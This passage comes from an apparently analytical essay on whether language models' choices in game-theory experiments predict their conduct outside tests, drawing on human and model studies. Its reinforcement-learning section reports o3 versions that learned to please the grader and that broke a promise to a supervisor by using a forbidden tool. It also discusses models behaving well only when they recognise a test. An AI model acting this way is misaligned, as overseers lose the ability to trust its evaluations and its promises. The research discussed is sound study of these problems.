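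This overlap fits the view that the default is itself a role. Phelps and Russell argue that a language model has no intrinsic character but can produce many characters, and that the "helpful assistant" users meet is one of them, typically set up by hidden text at the start of the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) adds some evidence by comparing the internal activity of the default assistant with that of many assigned roles, in models such as Llama 3.3 70B. Researchers can place the default on the same dimensions along which the roles differ. It is unusual on the main dimension, where it lies almost at one end, but it lies closer to the middle on the next nine.

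However, we would also expect this overlap if the model drew on its own values to play a part. A player who can take on a role may still have a disposition, just as an honest person can play a liar on stage. So even if a prompt can override a model's default, that doesn't establish that the default is only a role.

The Centipede experiment provides a more direct argument for treating the default as a fact about the model. All the models received the same prompts, yet GPT-5.1 always passed in the fair-end version while GPT-5.4 always stopped from the third turn on, so the difference must come from the models. If one model falls into a cooperative role under many different prompts and another doesn't, that is a lasting tendency to choose in certain ways, which is enough to count as a disposition. This holds even if training only determined which role the same text calls up in each model, as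 someone who favours the role view could argue.

This defence works only for defaults that return under many prompts, and the rewording experiments found several that didn't. It also doesn't establish whether a tendency belongs to the assistant character, in which case it might vanish when the model plays someone else, or to the model as a whole, in which case it should affect every character the model plays. Ye and colleagues advise researchers to state whether they are measuring a model's inherent disposition or its ability to simulate others, because the two may need different tests.

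An experiment could separate the two views by having GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 each play the Centipede game in several dozen roles that imply nothing about generosity, such as librarian, bus driver and medieval farmer. If the tendency belongs to the model, GPT-5.1 should pass more often than GPT-5.4 in nearly every role, even if both play differently as a farmer than as a librarian. If it belongs only to the assistant, the two models should play much alike when given the same role. The models might also differ in every role, with GPT-5.1 passing more often in some and GPT-5.4 in others. That would mean the two models associate different behaviour with the same role, and a profile of the default assistant would not help predict that behaviour.

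Existing results hint that some of a model's default behaviour survives a change of role. Many of the models that Saponara and colleagues conditioned kept their characteristic pattern of play, and Buscemi and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 often cooperated even when assigned a selfish personality. But the prompts in both experiments told the models what to value, and models may differ in how closely they follow such instructions. A model that follows them less closely would show more of its default behaviour, whether or not that behaviour was deeply ingrained. Roles unrelated to generosity avoid this problem because they give the model no instructions about sharing.

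Researchers could run a similar test inside a model. They would first find a direction that explains the model's default generosity, without instructing it to be generous or selfish, and then suppress that direction while the model plays the librarian or the farmer. If giving falls by a similar amount in every role, the roles share an internal cause of generosity that could reasonably be called the model's own. If giving falls only when the model plays the assistant, the generosity belongs to that character.

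## Whether choices in games predict conduct outside them

A player could choose consistently across games, wordings and roles and still behave quite differently in ordinary life. Researchers have studied this more thoroughly in people than in language models, and have found mostly weak links between people's choices in games and their conduct elsewhere.

### What people report doing

*Cooperative phenotype predicts climate change belief and pro-environmental behaviour* (Claessens, Kelly and colleagues, 2022) tested preregistered hypotheses by combining choices in paid games with answers to a national survey of New Zealand voters. The 897 players made five decisions, in a dictator game, both roles of a trust game, a public goods game and a four-player Stag Hunt, and the researchers used all five to estimate a single cooperativeness score for each player. The survey had asked them whether they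 believed in climate change and whether they had made sacrifices to their standard of living, such as driving less, to protect the environment.

Cooperativeness correlated at 0.10 with reported sacrifices and at 0.16 with belief in climate change. A correlation of 0.10 accounts for 1% of the variation in reported sacrifices. If both measures followed bell curves, the more cooperative of two randomly chosen players would also report the greater sacrifices about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

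Noise in the games can't explain much of why the correlation is so weak, because the method of combining the five decisions already removes most of that noise. Noise in the survey may explain some of it, since the survey measured the sacrifices with a single question. If that question had a reliability of 0.5, correcting for the survey noise would raise the correlation only to about 0.14.

The link also weakened when the researchers accounted for which political party people supported. Green Party supporters were more cooperative in the games than supporters of the two largest parties. The data fitted a model in which cooperativeness led people to believe in climate change, and that belief led them to make sacrifices, slightly better than one in which the sacrifices came before the belief. If the belief did come first, the games predicted conduct through a belief about one subject, and might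 not predict other conduct, such as whether someone returns a lost wallet. But the researchers say this kind of data can't establish what caused what.

### What people do when they don't expect a test

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, observed people's behaviour directly. They recruited 363 people to visit a London laboratory on three days of the same week. On the first day, participants filled in a questionnaire about how often they had done 20 kinds of good deed. On the second, they played seven dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games for real money. On the third, they did an unrelated task and collected their pay, which included plenty of coins. As they left, each of them met a research assistant who asked for something:

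| Request | People who met it | Share who helped or gave |
|---|---|---|
| Help carrying two light boxes | 50 | 88% |
| A loan of their phone for a quick call | 44 | 70% |
| Money for a children's charity | 59 | 58% |
| Money for an environmental charity | 73 | 33% |
| Money for the laboratory's research | 48 | 50% |

The researchers compared eight game decisions with behaviour in each situation, and with giving in the three money situations combined. Only one of the 48 correlations was statistically significant, fewer than the roughly two expected by chance. But people were fairly consistent within the laboratory, where two-thirds of the correlations between different game decisions were significant.

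However, the study was too small to detect weak links. With 50 people, a true correlation of 0.2 would reach significance only about 28% of the time. The combined measure of giving covered about 180 people, which raises that chance to roughly 77%, but a true correlation of 0.1 would still reach significance only 27% of the time. The results are good evidence against a strong link between games and giving, but they don't contradict the New Zealand study. Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez reach the same conclusion in the published version, *On the external validity of social preference games* (2019), and add a meta-analysis of earlier work. In 2015 they had warned that most earlier studies compared one game with one behaviour, and that researchers are more likely to publish a correlation than the lack of one.

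Predicting what people report about themselves differs from predicting what they do. A self-report covers many occasions, so one bad day has little effect on it, whereas a single act can depend on whether the person is in a hurry. There is also little to predict when people barely differ in how they act, as when nearly everyone agrees to carry the boxes. But people who like to think of themselves as generous may describe themselves that way and also act generously when they know that researchers are watching. This would make game choices correlate with self-reports even if these people behaved no differently from others elsewhere. Even so, no game decision in the London study correlated above 0.2 with the questionnaire.

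Ideally, a study would observe many acts by each person. Claessens and colleagues describe one that comes closer, in which groups who managed a forest together played public goods games. Groups with more members who cooperated when they expected others to do so had more crop trees per hectare. The state of a forest reflects many people's actions over a long time, and managing it is itself a public goods problem. But the finding is about groups, so it doesn't establish that the games predicted what any one member did.

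### Models in games and in longer tasks

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have ranked the same models by their cooperation in two-player matrix games and then by their conduct in a longer task, such as trading in a simulated market or negotiating for a user. So nobody knows whether the two rankings would agree.

The closest attempt is by Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*. They had 41 open-weight models play six ten-player games, then gave the same models a scientific task. Four teams of two or three AI agents, working in sequence and sharing one budget, analysed a dataset and wrote a report. Another model scored the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness on scales from 0 to 1.

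| Behaviour in the games | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made more effort when the lowest effort set everyone's payoff | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Took more from a shared resource | −0.065 | +0.651 | no clear effect |
| Took more from a shared resource when players could punish | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Contributed more to their own group's fund | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |
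| Withdrew more units to use in team production | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |

(Each figure is the estimated change in the score for a model one standard deviation higher on that behaviour, with everything else equal. The sixth game had very small effects.)

Kumar and colleagues conclude that cooperative profiles robustly predict performance, but cooperative choices often didn't go with better reports, as one would expect if cooperation helped the teams. For example, models that contributed more to their group wrote less accurate and less complete ones. The two largest estimates also can't be literally right. A model two standard deviations greedier than another in the first shared-resource game would score 1.3 points higher for quality, on a scale with a maximum of 1. The two versions of that game are so similar that models probably behave much alike in both, which makes it hard to estimate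 the effect of behaviour in one while holding behaviour in the other constant.

Only the last row has the same sign throughout, and the researchers interpret it as a benefit of conserving resources. In that game, however, workers contribute by withdrawing units. A worker loses one point for each unit withdrawn, and each unit improves the team's product, so a free-rider would withdraw nothing. If everyone withdraws the same whole number of units, the teams succeed only if that number is at least six. The negative figures might mean that wasteful models write worse reports, or that models that contribute less write better ones.

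There is also less evidence than the 3,473 experimental conditions suggest. Each of the 41 models has only one set of game scores, and the analysis uses 11 characteristics of each model to predict its reports. As described, the analysis has no term for other differences between models that affect the quality of their reports, so it treats repeated reports by one model as independent evidence and makes the estimates look too precise.

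The more basic limitation is that the quality of a report doesn't measure how cooperatively the models behaved. The researchers could check whether the models that took the most from the shared resource in the game also used the most of the shared budget at work. They published each model's average use of tokens, the units of text that the budget covered, although a model could use many because it is wordy rather than greedy.

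*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) measures conduct more directly, in a task where agents could help one another without giving anything up. The researchers automated the requests for help and the responses separately to find out which step failed. Several very capable models withheld information even though they understood the objective. Defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma wouldn't necessarily predict this, because someone who cares only slightly about others may defect when cooperating requires a large sacrifice but should still help when it requires none. Giving the agents a 10% incentive to share made the uncooperative models cooperate.

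Long tasks also create long histories, which can change how a model plays. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), models played a Prisoner's Dilemma without reasoning first. When they could see one past round, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time and Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B essentially 100%, so a short game would have ranked all three about equally. When they could see 80 past rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated only 25% of the time, while the other two stayed at essentially 100%.

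A model's choices also depend on the other player. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) covers all 276 pairings of 23 models, including each model with itself, and reports more cooperation between models that represent information similarly. A profile based on games between copies of one model could therefore overestimate how much it would cooperate with a competitor's model.

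### Remembering the answer to a famous game

Many people who play a Prisoner's Dilemma in an experiment have to work out what to do. A language model's training text almost certainly includes the game, its standard solution and a lot of moral commentary. The model may repeat an answer from that text instead of weighing the payoffs. Its choices could then be consistent across all the famous games but poorly predict what it would do in an unfamiliar situation with the same incentives.

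Some prompts make it easy for a model to recognise the game. Kumar and colleagues gave the games their usual names, such as "Common-Pool Resource Game". In another version, they called this game a "shared resource activity" and reworded the rest. Average behaviour across the games differed by only 0.007 between the two versions, on a scale from the best collective outcome to the selfish equilibrium. This suggests that names mattered little overall, but individual models may have shifted in opposite directions, and a model can still recognise a game by its rules.

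Earlier experiments give more reason for concern. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that cooperation disappeared when neutral labels replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect". Claude 4.5 Opus gave the textbook answer to every bare Prisoner's Dilemma table from Cobben and colleagues, although a model that worked out the dominant strategy from the numbers would give the same answer.

A researcher could separate memory from calculation by keeping the familiar Prisoner's Dilemma story but changing the payoffs to those of Harmony, where cooperating is each player's best choice. A model that defects because it remembers the solution to the Prisoner's Dilemma would choose wrongly. The researcher could also make the action called "cooperate" worse for both players, to detect a model that cooperates because it remembers cooperation as the admirable choice.

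### Choosing what the evaluator seems to want

People also try to please experimenters, and researchers have ways to discourage it. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) borrows one from psychology by presenting the Prisoner's Dilemma as a choice between investing in a "green" project and a "blue" one. These labels make it less obvious which choice is cooperative, but a model can still identify it by comparing the payoffs.

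The problem may be worse for models because of how companies train them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model can learn to do the tasks well, but it can also learn to work out what the grader rewards. A model that has learned to do this might cooperate in every game because it infers that researchers hope to see cooperation. If a payoff table looked like an exam question, it might give the equilibrium instead. Either way, its play could be very consistent without revealing how it would treat anyone outside the test.

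Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, developed a way to measure this tendency by changing what a model believes its grader wants. They trained the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. They didn't state the grader's wishes in the prompt because models can recognise such a statement as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

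They made two copies of each model. The first learned that the grader rewarded one behaviour, while users or OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The second learned the reverse. The measure is the difference between them:

grader gap = (rate of the behaviour when the grader wants it and the others don't) − (rate when the others want it and the grader doesn't)

The gap is positive if a model follows its grader's wishes, negative if it follows the other party's, and zero if it ignores both.

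The researchers applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run. They began with harmless matters of programming style, such as which quotation marks to use. The models often sided with the grader, and later versions did so more on average. Their preferences between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law changed much less.

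In a second experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | Taught that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
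|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version had broken the promise at a similarly high rate before it learned anything from the documents. It became honest after learning from them that the grader rewarded honesty, even though they also said that the company's leaders wanted the task finished. Someone who saw only the 9% figure might have concluded that this model keeps its promises.

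Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known party. It mostly identified the right party, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. The o3 versions had received no safety training, so the results don't describe the model the public used. The researchers also limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, which involved programming and honesty but no cooperation games.

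The same method would work for games. A researcher could teach one copy of a model that graders reward cooperation while users want it to maximise its points, teach another copy the reverse, and have both play the games in the battery. If the first copy's cooperation rate were higher by around 78 percentage points, the model's usual profile would mostly reflect its beliefs about the evaluator.

### What a profile is worth when deploying a model

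A company choosing a model to manage a computing budget shared by several teams could use a battery of games to decide quickly which models to examine more closely. Kumar and colleagues report that one run of all six games took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for one scientific job, and that about 20 runs give a fairly accurate estimate. If a model defects in Harmony, for example, the company should find out why before trusting it with the shared budget.

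The company would need to inspect the raw answers as well as the scores. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects the first release of its own benchmark, which had recorded default values as choices. Software that enters the same action whenever it can't read an answer will make a model look very consistent. The risk is greatest for models that reason at length and may run out of tokens before they answer.

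The company could also run the same battery again after an update to detect changes, because cooperation can differ greatly between versions, as Affonso found. A large change would be a reason to repeat more realistic tests, but finding none wouldn't be a good reason to skip them, because the new version might still behave differently at work.

A cooperative profile would not justify giving the model the budget without supervision. The company would first need to observe the model in trials that use its actual instructions, long histories and the other agents it will meet, and that preferably don't look like tests. If the model might be trying to please an evaluator, good behaviour in an obvious test is weak evidence of how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking. Bad behaviour can be more informative, unless the model was following an instruction to maximise its own points.

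The company also has to decide whether it wants cooperation at all. A buyer's agent that gives the seller a generous share of the gains is spending its user's money. When two shops set prices, cooperating in their Prisoner's Dilemma means keeping prices high, and the payoff table doesn't include the customers who pay those prices.
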